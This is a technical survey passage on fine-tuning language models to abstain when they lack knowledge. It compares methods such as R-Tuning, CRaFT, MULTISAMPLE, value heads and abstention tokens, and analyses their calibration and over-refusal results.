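Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) ran the closest direct test of a constant mix in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*. They measured how familiar each TriviaQA question was to Llama 2 7B by sampling 12 answers from the pretrained model and counting the wrong ones. A question with more than six wrong answers counted as unfamiliar. They then fine-tuned three versions of the model on these questions, changing only the targets.

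| Training targets | Replies as test questions become less familiar |
|---|---|
| The correct answer to every question | More and more wrong answers |
| "I don't know" on unfamiliar questions, correct answers on the rest | More and more abstentions |
| The same number of "I don't know" targets, spread regardless of familiarity | No change in the rate of abstention |

The version trained on the spread-out targets abstained about as often on questions it knew well as on questions it knew nothing about, as frequency matching predicts. The loss would have corrected any tendency to abstain more on unfamiliar questions, because the training set included such questions with the same share of abstentions. The test questions came from the same dataset, so we can't infer from this result how often the model would abstain on questions much less familiar than any in training.

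Each question had only one target, so the targets conflicted only across different questions. If copies of every question were paired with both targets, as in the World Cup example, the loss would determine the abstention rate for each question separately, so the same rate across questions should be at least as likely. Kang and colleagues didn't test that design, and they tried only one model and one mixing ratio on TriviaQA.

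### A default guess for unfamiliar questions

Kang and colleagues explain their results with what they call a blind guess. On a familiar question, the pretrained model already associates the question with its answer, so training can easily make that answer more likely. On an unfamiliar question there is little to build on. The model can still lower its loss by learning what replies to unfamiliar questions usually look like. The best single guess for all of them is

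P_unf = arg min_P Σ L(P, s_i),

where the sum covers the unfamiliar training questions, s_i is the target for question i, L is the loss and P is one distribution over replies. With the usual fine-tuning loss, P_unf is the distribution of targets among those questions. This is frequency matching over a group of questions that the model can't tell apart.

Suppose 40% of the training questions are unfamiliar. If they all have "I don't know" as their target, the model learns to abstain on every unfamiliar question. If a random 40% of all questions have that target instead, the model learns to abstain on 40% of unfamiliar questions and give plausible but usually wrong answers to the rest. It also abstains on 40% of familiar questions, but its answers to the others are mostly right.

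Kang and colleagues also tested the default guess on MMLU, where they could read the probabilities of the four options directly. In one training set, the letters A to D were equally common as targets. In another, this was true only for familiar questions, and the targets for unfamiliar questions were half B and half C. As test questions became less familiar, the model trained on the first set approached 25% on each letter, while the model trained on the second approached 50% on B and 50% on C. The models had learned the proportions of the conflicting targets and applied them to new questions. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that their account is less specific about partly familiar questions.

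An experiment on a newer model, Qwen3 4B, supports the same explanation. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) trained it on 1,777 ordinary replies and 302 refusals to prompts that the model knew too little to answer. They kept these numbers fixed and changed only the facts in the ordinary replies, using facts the base model could recall, facts it couldn't, or an equal number of each. They then asked for biographies of 500 people.

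When the training replies contained only known facts, the model refused 214 of the 500 requests. It refused 13 when half the facts were unknown and 4 when all of them were. On a broader set of 500 topics, refusals fell from 97 to 45 to 22 across the same three conditions. The number of refusals in training therefore mattered less than what the other examples taught the model to do when it lacked the facts. The replies with unknown facts were also shorter, averaging 12.6 claims compared with 16.5, which may account for some of the difference.

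Ordinary fine-tuning can make a model stop abstaining. *SEAT* (2025) reports that Llama 3 8B Instruct abstained on questions about invented entities, but often answered such questions confidently after fine-tuning on invented facts. This matches the behavior of the Llama 2 version trained only on answers.

### Starting from a mix and adding rewards

Kang and colleagues also used reinforcement learning on TriviaQA. They started from a model they had fine-tuned to reply "I don't know" 40% of the time and give the correct answer 60% of the time. In one run, a correct answer earned 2 points, a wrong answer lost 3, and an abstention scored zero. In another run, an abstention also lost 3 points.

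When abstaining scores zero, answering is better only if the answer has more than a 60% chance of being right. When abstaining is penalized as much as a wrong answer, answering is never worse. Accordingly, as questions became less familiar, the model with no penalty for abstaining abstained more, and the one penalized for abstaining guessed more.

The 40/60 mix was useful here because reinforcement learning can reward an abstention only if the model sometimes produces one. The rewards then gave the model a reason to abstain on some questions and not others, which a constant mix does not provide.

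### Choosing labels from the model's mistakes

Developers who want a model to abstain usually assign "I don't know" targets to the questions it gets wrong. In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) had a model answer every training question once and compared its answers with the correct ones. In the main form of their method, every target keeps the correct answer, followed by "I am sure" if the model was right and "I am unsure" if it was wrong. In a variant, an expression of uncertainty replaces the answer. Later papers often call this variant R-Tuning, and it is the form that produces a conflict between answering and abstaining.

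Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, sampled ten answers per question from Llama 2 7B Chat and kept the answer as the target only if all ten were right. Zhu and colleagues cite this paper's fall from 45.05% to 28.57% on TriviaQA as evidence of over-refusal. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, the fall was from 24.65% to 15.93%.

In each pair, the starting figure is the share of questions that the model answered correctly ten times out of ten, whereas the final figure is the share that the tuned model answered correctly under greedy decoding. Zhu and colleagues measured the same starting model's ordinary accuracy at 54.0% on TriviaQA and 29.3% on Natural Questions, so the loss of correct answers was probably larger than the difference between the cited figures. Some of that loss was deliberate, because even a question that the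 model got right nine times out of ten had "I don't know" as its target.

Even so, the tuned model's refusal rate varied widely. On TriviaQA, it refused 43% of the questions it had answered correctly in all ten attempts and 84% of the others. Cheng and colleagues also trained the same model on labels that reflected the knowledge of two other models, Mistral 7B and Baichuan2 7B. The refusal rates below are calculated from their published shares.

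| Source of the labels | Refuses questions it knew | Refuses other questions | Correct answers, as a share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 43% | 84% | 28.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 61% | 92% | 18.4% |
| Baichuan2 7B | 81% | 97% | 8.9% |

When the labels came from another model, the gap between the two refusal rates shrank from 41 points to 31 in one set and 16 in the other. Some gap probably remained because questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for others too. But these sets also contained more "I don't know" targets, which would raise refusals on every kind of question. A fair comparison would have kept the number of "I don't know" targets fixed, as Kang and colleagues did.

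Abstention labels can also depend on retrieved documents rather than on any model's knowledge. Trust-Align, for example, trains models to abstain whenever the documents don't state the answer. *DeclineCraft* (2026) tested it on a benchmark that also accepts answers from the model's own memory. The 3-billion-parameter version correctly abstained on 89.3% of unanswerable questions, up from 35.7% before tuning, but it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones. Part of the change came from the prompt. With the same prompt template, the untuned model correctly abstained on 75.7% of unanswerable questions and attempted 75.9% of answerable ones.

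### Similar questions with opposite labels

Zhu and colleagues attribute over-refusal to two kinds of conflict in labels chosen from a model's mistakes. They call near-duplicate questions with opposite targets static conflicts, and they measure how common these are with the conflict rate for similar samples (CRSS):

CRSS = (number of "I don't know" questions i for which max_j cos(r_i, r_j) > τ) / (number of "I don't know" questions).

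Here r_i is the model's internal vector for question i, taken from its last hidden layer, and j runs over the questions whose targets are answers. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. If 300 of 1,000 "I don't know" questions have a neighbour whose cosine is above the cutoff τ, the conflict rate is 0.3.

The formula uses only the closest question with an answer as its target. An "I don't know" question with one such neighbour and fifty neighbours whose target is also "I don't know" counts as a conflict, although a model would learn its target with little difficulty. Adding more questions can also raise the rate, because each one is another possible neighbour. A high rate shows that the two groups overlap, but not how evenly the labels are split where they overlap.

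Overlap alone also doesn't explain why a model would refuse too often rather than too rarely. A model that matches the share of "I don't know" targets in a group of similar questions refuses some questions it can answer correctly and attempts some it can't. An imbalance between the two kinds of label makes one of these errors more common, and Zhu and colleagues used four "I don't know" examples for every example with an answer in all their refusal training.

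That ratio makes a large difference. Llama 3 8B's own accuracy was below 0.5 on about 48% of the TriviaQA training questions. If a developer samples at random from those questions and from the rest to get four "I don't know" targets per answer, a group of similar questions in which 30% are below 0.5 would end up with about 65% "I don't know" targets. Under greedy decoding, the model would switch from usually answering the questions in this group to always refusing them, although it could answer most of them correctly.

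### Labels that go out of date

Zhu and colleagues use the term "dynamic conflict" for an "I don't know" target that goes out of date during training. Their 69% figure for MMLU comes from rehearsal training, their name for the brief fine-tuning on questions the model already answered well.

That figure is the share of Llama 3 8B's initially weak questions that improved (3,571 of 5,175). On TriviaQA, the share was 12% with 200 to 3,000 rehearsal examples and 23% with 8,000. The large fall in correct answers was also on TriviaQA, so outdated labels can explain at most a small part of it. Rehearsal training also contains no "I don't know" targets. In actual refusal training, four out of five examples push the model towards abstaining, so fewer questions may improve.

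### What filtering the conflicts recovers

Zhu and colleagues' remedy, CRaFT, removes examples in two steps. It first drops questions that the model answered poorly but improved on during rehearsal. Of the rest, it keeps the known questions on which the model was most certain and the unknown questions on which it was least certain. For open questions, certainty is the average similarity between ten sampled answers. Certainty should change more smoothly than correctness across similar questions, so the second step should separate the known questions from the unknown ones.

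The table shows TriviaQA results as percentages of all questions. In every row except the first, the test prompt told the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer.

| Training | Llama 2 7B: right | Wrong | Abstained | Llama 3 8B: right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, ordinary prompt | 54.0 | 46.0 | 0 | 66.8 | 33.2 | 0 |
| None | 37.0 | 21.7 | 41.3 | 53.9 | 20.8 | 25.3 |
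| Answers only | 48.6 | 44.5 | 6.9 | 55.0 | 38.1 | 6.9 |
| Labels from mistakes | 41.3 | 18.3 | 40.4 | 45.4 | 13.2 | 41.4 |
| Labels from mistakes, certainty filter | 45.2 | 20.5 | 34.3 | 49.1 | 18.0 | 32.9 |
| Labels from mistakes, rehearsal filter | 38.5 | 15.7 | 45.8 | 43.0 | 11.2 | 45.8 |
| CRaFT (both filters) | 38.5 | 12.9 | 48.6 | 43.5 | 10.9 | 45.6 |

Filtering by certainty is the best evidence for the static explanation. It raised the share of right answers by nearly four percentage points in both models, with the same ratio of answers to abstentions in training. For Llama 2, about 64% of the additional answers were right, compared with 54% when it answered every question. For Llama 3, only 44% were right, so the filter mostly made the model less cautious. On MMLU, the same filter reduced the share of right answers in both models.

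The rehearsal filter didn't recover any right answers on TriviaQA. With both filters, CRaFT produced fewer right answers than training on the unfiltered labels in seven of the eight combinations of model and test set. Its advantage was that it also produced fewer wrong answers. On MMLU, for example, Llama 3's right answers fell from 63.9% to 53.3% and its wrong answers from 21.6% to 9.6%.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that CRaFT reduces over-refusal because it improves their Truthful Helpfulness Score. The score works out to

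right − wrong × (initial right / initial wrong).

A model that abstains at a constant rate scores zero, because its right and wrong answers shrink by the same proportion, so the score is a good test for abstentions that are unrelated to knowledge. On TriviaQA, CRaFT raised Llama 3's score from 18.8 to 21.5. But a wrong answer here lowers the score about twice as much as a right answer raises it, so a model can also score higher by refusing more of the questions it is least certain about, even if it would have answered half of them correctly. That would explain the results at least as well as a reduction in over-refusal.

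The table also shows that the measured effect of training depends on the baseline. The test prompt alone cut Llama 2's right answers from 54.0% to 37.0%, and training on labels from mistakes then raised them to 41.3%. Llama 3's right answers fell by 21.4 points with refusal training, but training on answers alone lowered them by 11.8 points, more than half as much. Its wrong answers increased, so part of the loss came from less accurate answers rather than conflicting labels.

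### Do newer experiments support the explanation?

An, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Purging the Gray Zone*, tested the static explanation on Qwen3 8B. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the model's internal vector for a question whether the model will answer correctly. Questions near the probe's dividing line are the hardest for it to classify. They then fine-tuned the model on the quarter of questions farthest from the line, a quarter from the middle, or the quarter nearest to it.

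The reliability score combines performance on questions the original model got right and questions it got wrong. On TriviaQA, it was 77.6 after training on the farthest quarter, 74.6 for the middle and 73.2 for the nearest. The static explanation predicts this order, but the differences are modest. The labels also came from the probe, which was barely better than chance near the line, so wrong labels may account for some of the 4.4-point gap between the farthest and nearest quarters. A simpler filter kept only questions the model had answered correctly in all ten samples or in none. Training on those questions gave a score of 76.2, compared with 75.0 for R-Tuning without a filter.

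In *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?*, Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026) fine-tuned six Llama 3 and Qwen3 models to abstain wherever their original confidence was low, and compared them with models trained on labels based on mistakes. At about the same coverage, error rates did not detectably differ on any model. If scattered labels were a major problem, the confidence labels should have worked better, because similar questions tend to have similar confidence. With only 700 training questions and one run per model, the experiment could have missed a small difference.

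Both kinds of label caused heavy over-refusal. Llama 3.1 8B answered 55.5% of questions correctly before training. After training with labels based on confidence, it answered only 38% of questions and got about 84% of those right, so the share of all questions it answered correctly fell to about 32%.

Conflicts within the training set also don't easily explain results on other datasets. An and Xu (2025), in *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*, applied R-Tuning to ParaRel, a set of questions about relations, such as the one between a person and their birthplace. Llama 3 8B's accuracy fell from 48.8% to 40.5% on new ParaRel questions, and from 68.4% to 26.3% on TriviaQA, which wasn't in the training data. Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy fell from 44.1% to 31.8% on ParaRel and from 51.7% to 15.1% on TriviaQA. The default guess that Kang and colleagues describe fits these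 results better. A model that has learned to abstain on anything unfamiliar may treat a new style of question as unfamiliar, even when it knows the answer.

Static conflict therefore plausibly contributes to over-refusal, accounting for a few points in the experiments that come closest to isolating it. The evidence for dynamic conflict is weaker, and most of the effect can be explained without either. *GRAIT* (2025) describes a more general gradient-based mechanism, in which training on an "I don't know" example can also make that reply more likely on questions the model knows. This could happen without any near-duplicates because the reply has the same wording everywhere.

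The balance of the training examples has a more consistent effect. An and colleagues kept the training set at 20,000 questions and varied the share that had answers as targets. As that share rose, the models gave more right answers but also more wrong ones. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) reports that the model abstained too often, including on questions it could answer, when training gave extra weight to examples it knew little about.

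Even the order of training can matter. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) compared models that learned to refuse harmful requests and questions whose answers they didn't know in different orders. Learning the safety refusals first substantially reduced the number of correct answers, while learning them second preserved most of the models' knowledge.

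## What happens when the mix follows how often the model is right?

A label based on a single sampled answer doesn't record how often the model gets a question right. If the model is right nine times out of ten, one wrong sample gives the question the same "I don't know" target as a question the model never gets right. Kadavath and colleagues had already avoided this in 2022 by turning each of 30 sampled answers to a TriviaQA question into an "I know" or "I don't know" label. The share of "I don't know" labels for each question therefore estimated 1 − p, the model's chance of getting it wrong.

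The labels were used to train the whole model along with a separate output, called a value head. The head takes the model's internal vector at the last token of the question and returns a probability that the model knows the answer. If 20 of the model's 30 answers to a question are right, frequency matching predicts that the head will return 0.67.

In the World Cup example, every "I don't know" copy takes probability away from "Uruguay". A separate output avoids this problem because the value head divides probability only between its own two labels. The head also outputs the probability itself, so a user can apply any threshold. Kadavath and colleagues considered having the model state its confidence as a percentage instead. They hoped that examples in the prompt would then help the model with new kinds of question, but early experiments showed no major gain.

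They trained on 7,680 labels at a time and found that using a larger batch than usual was important because the labels were so noisy. Averaging over 7,680 independent labels makes the random part of an update about 88 times smaller than it would be with one label (√7,680 ≈ 88).

A model's accuracy can also differ from knowledge in the ordinary sense. Owain Evans, an AI researcher, gave Kadavath and colleagues the example of asking a model to name a composite integer between 1 and 100. A model that picks numbers at random would be right about 75% of the time, without any knowledge of which numbers are composite.

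### Good calibration on trivia, poor calibration elsewhere

The value head of the largest, 52-billion-parameter model was very well calibrated on TriviaQA questions outside the training set. Smaller models had larger calibration errors. Kadavath and colleagues then tested the same head on other tasks, and trained a second head on four tasks together.

The table gives the AUROC and the Brier score. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the model's accuracy on the question is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise. Lower Brier scores are better, and a head that always predicted 50% would score 0.25.

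| Test task | AUROC, trained on TriviaQA | AUROC, trained on four tasks | Brier score, trained on TriviaQA | Brier score, trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| LAMBADA (missing last word of a passage) | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K (school maths problems, in neither training set) | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

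On LAMBADA, the head trained only on trivia did much worse than a constant prediction of 0.5. It gave low probabilities to nearly every passage, including those the model could complete. For a passage the model knows, a prediction of 0.2 adds 0.64 to the sum of squared errors, while a prediction of 0.5 adds 0.25. Adding LAMBADA to the training data cut the Brier score from 0.431 to 0.108.

The arithmetic results are a milder case. The trivia head ranked arithmetic questions very well, with an AUROC of 0.928, but its probabilities were at the wrong level. A developer could use a few labelled arithmetic problems to map the old probabilities to new ones. This wouldn't help much on LAMBADA, because the ranking was also poor.

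GSM8K is the only real test of whether training on more tasks helps with a new one. Training on more tasks raised the AUROC from 0.624 to 0.752, but the head went from underconfident to overconfident. The second head's Brier score of 0.121 makes it look better than it is, because the model fails most GSM8K problems and a low prediction is nearly always right.

The head did respond sensibly to some changes to the prompt that it had never trained on. It gave a probability of 18% for the question "What state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013?" and 78% when the prompt included a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame. Correct hints for GSM8K problems raised the probability more than wrong ones did, and hints copied from other problems lowered it.

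### Does the model recognize its own gaps or just hard questions?

A classifier could do well on TriviaQA by learning which questions are hard for everyone, rather than which ones a particular model can answer. Kadavath and colleagues tried to separate these explanations using two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, with the same design but different pretraining text. They trained a value head for each, then looked at questions that only one model got right.

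| | 650 questions only A got right | 826 questions only B got right |
|---|---|---|
| Average prediction of A's head | 46.3% | 40.8% |
| Average prediction of B's head | 40.9% | 47.7% |

Each head gave higher probabilities to the group of questions its own model got right. If the heads measured only general difficulty, both should have ranked the two groups the same way. The gaps were only 5.5 and 6.8 percentage points, but many of these questions may have been borderline for both models, which would keep the gaps small even if the heads had good access to what each model knew.

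A second test swapped the labels. Starting from B predicted B's accuracy better than starting from A did, with AUROCs of 0.872 and 0.846. Both starting points predicted A's accuracy equally well, with an AUROC of 0.863. There is therefore some evidence of self-knowledge, but it is weak, and how hard a question is in general probably explains much of the head's success.

A head that recognizes hard questions is still useful to users. It will do badly on questions that are hard for most models but easy for this one, and on easy-looking questions that this model gets wrong.

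### Putting the mix into the replies

Yang and colleagues applied the same mixing ratio to the model's written answers. Of the ten sampled answers, their MULTISAMPLE method keeps each correct one as a target, in the model's own wording, and replaces each wrong one with "I apologize, but I'm not able to provide an answer to the question." These targets conflict in the strict sense because the input is identical in all ten copies.

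They compared this with three methods that use one target per question, training Llama 2 Chat 13B on the same 8,000 TriviaQA questions each time. In ABSOLUTE, the target is an abstention only if none of the ten sampled answers was correct. The other two methods use abstentions for the same questions but add a statement of confidence to the remaining answers, either as a percentage or in words such as "I'm fairly confident that". All figures below are percentages.

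| Method | Prudence | Over-conservativeness | Honesty score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 33.8 | 12.5 | 60.6 | 64.7 |
| ABSOLUTE | 47.7 | 9.9 | 68.9 | 71.3 |
| Confidence as a percentage | 61.1 | 12.4 | 74.4 | 69.8 |
| Confidence in words | 58.9 | 10.7 | 74.1 | 73.3 |
| MULTISAMPLE | 67.7 | 15.9 | 75.9 | 68.9 |

The honesty score is the average of prudence and 100 minus over-conservativeness. A model that abstained on 40% of questions at random would score about 40 on both measures and 50 on honesty, so the score is a reasonable test of whether a model abstains mainly when it doesn't know the answer. The MULTISAMPLE model scored well above 50, because it abstained on about two-thirds of the questions it couldn't answer and only about one-sixth of those it had answered correctly before training.

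The accuracy column needs careful reading because Yang and colleagues count a reply as accurate if it declines to answer but gives the correct answer anyway. Before training, the model was right on 73.7% of questions. If it then abstained on 15.9% of those, it can have answered at most 62.0% of all questions correctly both times. The other 6.9 points of its accuracy after training must come from questions it newly got right and from replies that declined but gave the correct answer.

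### How much of the gain comes from conflicting targets?

MULTISAMPLE beats ABSOLUTE by seven points on the honesty score, but the two methods differ in more than whether the targets conflict. The first difference is the cutoff. On a question the model gets right 30% of the time, ABSOLUTE always trains it to answer, while seven of MULTISAMPLE's ten targets are abstentions. More generally, abstentions make up 1 − p of MULTISAMPLE's targets, where p is the model's accuracy on the question. Yang and colleagues tested with greedy decoding, under which this mix should act like a threshold between about 0.5 and 0.62 if the correct answer has a single wording. A model with that threshold would abstain more than one with ABSOLUTE's threshold of 0.1, both on questions it can't answer and on questions it can. The table shows this pattern. When Yang and colleagues raised ABSOLUTE's threshold, its prudence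 and over-conservativeness both rose.

MULTISAMPLE also trained for longer, with 10,000 updates compared with 2,000 for the other methods. It made one pass through 80,000 examples (ten copies of each of 8,000 questions), while the other methods made two passes through 8,000 examples, all in batches of eight.

The two confidence methods are a better comparison. They abstain on the same training questions as ABSOLUTE and train for the same number of updates, but their honesty scores are more than five points higher than its score. Telling the model how often it was right on the questions it answered evidently helped it recognize questions it should decline. MULTISAMPLE conveys the same information through the proportions of its targets. Its honesty score is only 1.5 to 1.8 points higher than those of the confidence methods, and its accuracy is lower. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come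 from graded information about the model's own accuracy, which a developer can supply without conflicting targets.

The comparison uses greedy decoding, so it also doesn't measure whether the trained model abstains in about 70% of samples when its own accuracy was 0.3. That result would matter most for frequency matching. The theory behind the calibration results of Nakkiran and colleagues gives some reason to expect this rate on questions like those in training. Under this theory, training with cross-entropy produces calibrated answers when the model can predict the distribution of its own answers from the question alone. MULTISAMPLE depends on a similar ability, because the first word usually determines whether the response is "I apologize" or an answer.

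### Moving probability to an abstention token

In 2024, a third approach did without question sets altogether. Cohen, Dobler and colleagues (2024), in *I Don't Know*, add a new abstention token to the model's vocabulary and continue pretraining on ordinary text. When the model's most probable next token is wrong, part of the target moves from the correct token to the abstention token. The loss is then

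−(1 − λ) ln q_correct − λ ln q_abstain,

where the q's are the model's probabilities for the two tokens. This is the loss for a soft label with a mixing ratio of λ. The ratio, which Cohen and colleagues call the uncertainty factor, is

λ = Π × (1 − q_correct / q_max),

where q_max is the probability of the model's top token and Π is a cap, set to one half.

Suppose the text is "Paris is the capital of France", and after "of" the model gives "Germany" a probability of 0.4 and "France" 0.1. Then λ is 0.5 × (1 − 0.1/0.4) = 0.375, so the target is 62.5% "France" and 37.5% abstention. If "France" had a probability of 0.3 instead, λ would be 0.125.

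If "France" is already the top token, λ is zero and the loss is the ordinary loss plus a penalty of −ln(1 − q_abstain) for needless abstention. If the model gives the abstention token a probability of 0.2, the penalty is 0.22.

The cap ensures that the abstention token never has a larger share of a target than the correct token, but the trained model can still give abstention the highest probability on facts it hasn't learned. For example, the training data might contain a thousand unfamiliar sentences that the model can't distinguish, each with a different correct ending and a λ near 0.5. Each ending appears in only one sentence's target, while abstention makes up about half of every target. A model that matches these frequencies gives abstention a probability of about 0.5 and each ending about 0.0005. This is the default guess that Kang and colleagues described, with the abstention token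 in place of a written reply.

λ depends on the model's errors, but it isn't the same as 1 − p. If the correct token has probability p = 0.3 and the rest is spread over many unlikely tokens, the correct token is still the top one, so λ is zero, while 1 − p is 0.7. Cohen and colleagues' method therefore teaches the model to abstain when its top choice is wrong, which suits greedy decoding better.

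Ordinary text also has many places with more than one good continuation. Suppose "She is excellent at her role as a" is followed by "doctor" half the time, "lawyer" 30% of the time and "mother" 20%. A model that has learned these frequencies perfectly still gets a λ of 0.2 whenever the next word is "lawyer" and 0.3 whenever it is "mother". On average, 12% of the target goes to abstention, although the model has nothing left to learn here. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the loss doesn't suit every token and suggest limiting it to tokens such as names.

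### What the abstention token achieved

Cohen and colleagues trained Mistral-7B this way on about a billion tokens and compared it with three methods that leave the model unchanged. The first keeps the model's answer only if the first token's probability is above a threshold tuned on separate questions. The second prompts the model to judge whether its completed sentence is true and keeps the answer only if the reply is "true". The third, based on semantic entropy, samples several answers, groups them by meaning, and keeps an answer only if the largest group contains more than half of the samples.

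The table shows results on two trivia sets, with the questions reworded as sentences to complete. Coverage is calculated from the published precision and recall. All figures are percentages.

| Method | TriviaQA: coverage | Selective accuracy | Right, of all questions | PopQA: coverage | Selective accuracy | Right, of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 100 | 52.0 | 52.0 | 100 | 35.5 | 35.5 |
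| Confidence threshold | 58 | 70.4 | 41.1 | 32 | 64.6 | 20.6 |
| True/false check | 81 | 58.8 | 47.5 | 72 | 40.3 | 29.0 |
| Semantic entropy | 77 | 68.5 | 52.5 | 30 | 68.7 | 20.4 |
| Abstention token | 72 | 72.5 | 52.0 | 26 | 78.1 | 20.5 |

On TriviaQA, the trained model gave as many right answers as before, while its wrong answers fell from 48.0% of questions to 19.7%. On PopQA, which asks about less famous people and things, it gave 42% fewer right answers, but its wrong answers fell from 64.5% to 5.7%. With one point for a right answer and minus one for a wrong one, it scored 14.8 points per 100 questions on PopQA, compared with 11.1 for semantic entropy, 9.3 for the threshold and −14.0 for the true/false check.

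The extra text doesn't explain the improvement, because the same model's accuracy hardly changed when Cohen and colleagues trained it on the same text with the ordinary loss. On the three other sets of facts they tested, the advantage over semantic entropy was only 0.5 to 1.8 points of selective accuracy. The practical advantage is speed, because semantic entropy needs several samples for every question.

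The threshold is a weaker baseline than it may seem because it uses only the probability of the first token. The comparison also reports just one setting for each dataset. A curve of accuracy against coverage would show whether the trained model is better at choosing which questions to answer or just has a different cutoff.

Cohen and colleagues also tried a fixed λ in place of one that varies with the model's prediction. The varying λ caused fewer abstentions on questions the original model had answered correctly, with little loss of useful abstentions. This supports the idea that the mix should follow the model's errors.

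Cohen and colleagues checked 200 of Mistral's remaining wrong replies by hand and found that 68.5% were the same wrong answers the original model gave. Another 16% were abstentions in ordinary words, such as "unknown" or "mystery", so the training had affected more than the new token.

Among the Pythia models tested, which ranged from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, smaller models answered a smaller share of questions correctly, and that share collapsed in the two smallest. At the worst point of training, none of the 160-million-parameter model's predictions was correct. The collapse seems to have happened because the new token's initial probability was so small that the computer rounded it to zero, which made the loss and the updates enormous. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a better starting value might prevent this, so the collapse doesn't show that small models lack a usable signal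 of their own uncertainty.

*Pretrained LLMs Learn Multiple Types of Uncertainty (2025)* reports that after training with the abstention token, the model's internal vectors predicted more accurately whether its answers would be correct. Instruction tuning had a similar effect in the same experiments, so the benefit may not be specific to abstention training.

### Have graded targets improved since?

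*Alleviating Hallucinations from Knowledge Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Huang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar token in a supervised fine-tuning method called SEAL. When the model's top token differs from the target token, SEAL moves part of the target probability to a rejection token. According to *PRISM (2026)*, which uses SEAL as a baseline, the loss also discourages abstention where the model could have predicted correctly. At each generation step, SEAL uses the rejection token's probability to steer the model away from risky continuations, so that probability can be useful even when the model doesn't abstain.

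*What Models Know, How Well They Know It* gives a training example more weight the more often the model answers its question correctly. The researchers sample five answers per question, using different examples in each prompt. A question with no correct samples gets a weight of 1/6 in the loss, and one with five gets a weight of 1. The target changes only when no sample is correct, in which case an abstention token is added after the correct answer.

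Nevertheless, the more accurate the trained model was on test questions, the less often it abstained. No training question had conflicting targets, so this graded behaviour must have come from differences between questions. The zero-accuracy questions probably resembled other hard questions more than easy ones, and the model blended the targets of questions it could not tell apart.

On Llama 3.2 3B, the researchers compared this with R-Tuning, which labels each question from a single answer. They report that a score combining accuracy and abstention rose from 2.7 to 11.3 on general questions and from 9.9 to 38.1 on science questions. Their published figures also allow a simpler comparison of the shares of right and wrong answers that each model marked with the abstention token.

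| Questions | R-Tuning: right answers marked | R-Tuning: wrong answers marked | Weighted method: right answers marked | Weighted method: wrong answers marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General (HaluEval) | 50% | 90% | 11% | 56% |
| Medical (MedQA) | 75% | 90% | 22% | 51% |
| Science (SciQ) | 44% | 74% | 4% | 22% |

The weighted method mainly abstains less than R-Tuning. The gap between the two rates, which would be zero if a model marked right and wrong answers equally often, rises from 39 to 45 points on general questions and from 14 to 29 on medical ones, but falls from 29 to 19 on science questions. On science, the weighted model leaves 78% of its wrong answers unmarked, yet the combined score still rises almost fourfold because R-Tuning marks so many right answers.

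The weights also account for less of the change than the stricter rule for assigning abstentions. With equal weights, the new labels cut the share of right answers marked on general questions from 50% to 22%, and the weights then cut it to 11%. Weighting can't create abstention unless the targets change. When Asaria and colleagues gave extra weight to low-confidence questions but kept answers as the targets, the model made as many errors as before.

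Placing the token after the answer worked better overall than placing it first or using it alone. When the token comes last, the model can judge the particular answer it has written, rather than having to judge its accuracy before writing anything. But the user then has to decide what to do with an answer that comes with a warning.

SEAL and the weighted method performed about equally well. SEAL's combined score was higher on three of five datasets, equal on one and lower on one. Its accuracy was about four points lower on the two datasets unlike its training questions.

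An and Xu tried graded confidence as a reward in reinforcement learning. On new datasets, their model refused fewer answerable questions than one fine-tuned on fixed abstention targets, but it gave more wrong answers. In most cases, it made more good decisions, counting both right answers and justified abstentions, than the methods they compared it with.

These methods improve on R-Tuning in several respects, but none of the comparisons includes MULTISAMPLE or keeps the number of abstention targets fixed while changing only how closely they follow the model's accuracy. It is therefore still unclear whether graded targets have improved since 2023.

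### What carries over to new questions

Yang and colleagues tested their models on three sets of questions outside TriviaQA. MULTISAMPLE's honesty score was 75.9 on TriviaQA but 70.2 on real Google queries. Prudence fell only from 67.7 to 64.7, while over-conservativeness rose from 15.9 to 24.4, so unfamiliar questions increased the model's excess caution more than its recklessness.

The other two sets were extreme cases. One contained 1,000 questions, each about who wrote a particular scientific paper from 2023, which the model couldn't have known. MULTISAMPLE abstained on 86.2% of them and ABSOLUTE on 34.2%. The other contained 1,000 easy questions that the model had written and could answer. MULTISAMPLE wrongly abstained on 9.4% of these and ABSOLUTE on 8.0%. The training data had no questions like the ones about papers, so a model couldn't have learned from it to recognize them by their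 wording, even though they all had the same form.

On multiple-choice questions from MMLU, however, the MULTISAMPLE model declined only 9.5% of those it couldn't answer. When Yang and colleagues added 284 MMLU questions to the training set, this share, called prudence, rose to 79.0%. But over-conservativeness also rose, from 4.2% to 44.6%, and accuracy fell from 49.9% to 33.7%. The few added examples taught the model that it could abstain on multiple-choice questions, but not which ones to decline.

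The best check of the weighted method is the share of its abstentions that fall on wrong answers. Random abstention would give a share equal to the model's error rate. On RefuNQ and SelfAware, two sets that mix answerable and unanswerable questions, the shares were 91.0% and 87.5%, against error rates of 78.5% and 69.1%. Some ability to choose when to abstain therefore carried over, but the gains over chance were only 12.5 and 18.4 percentage points.

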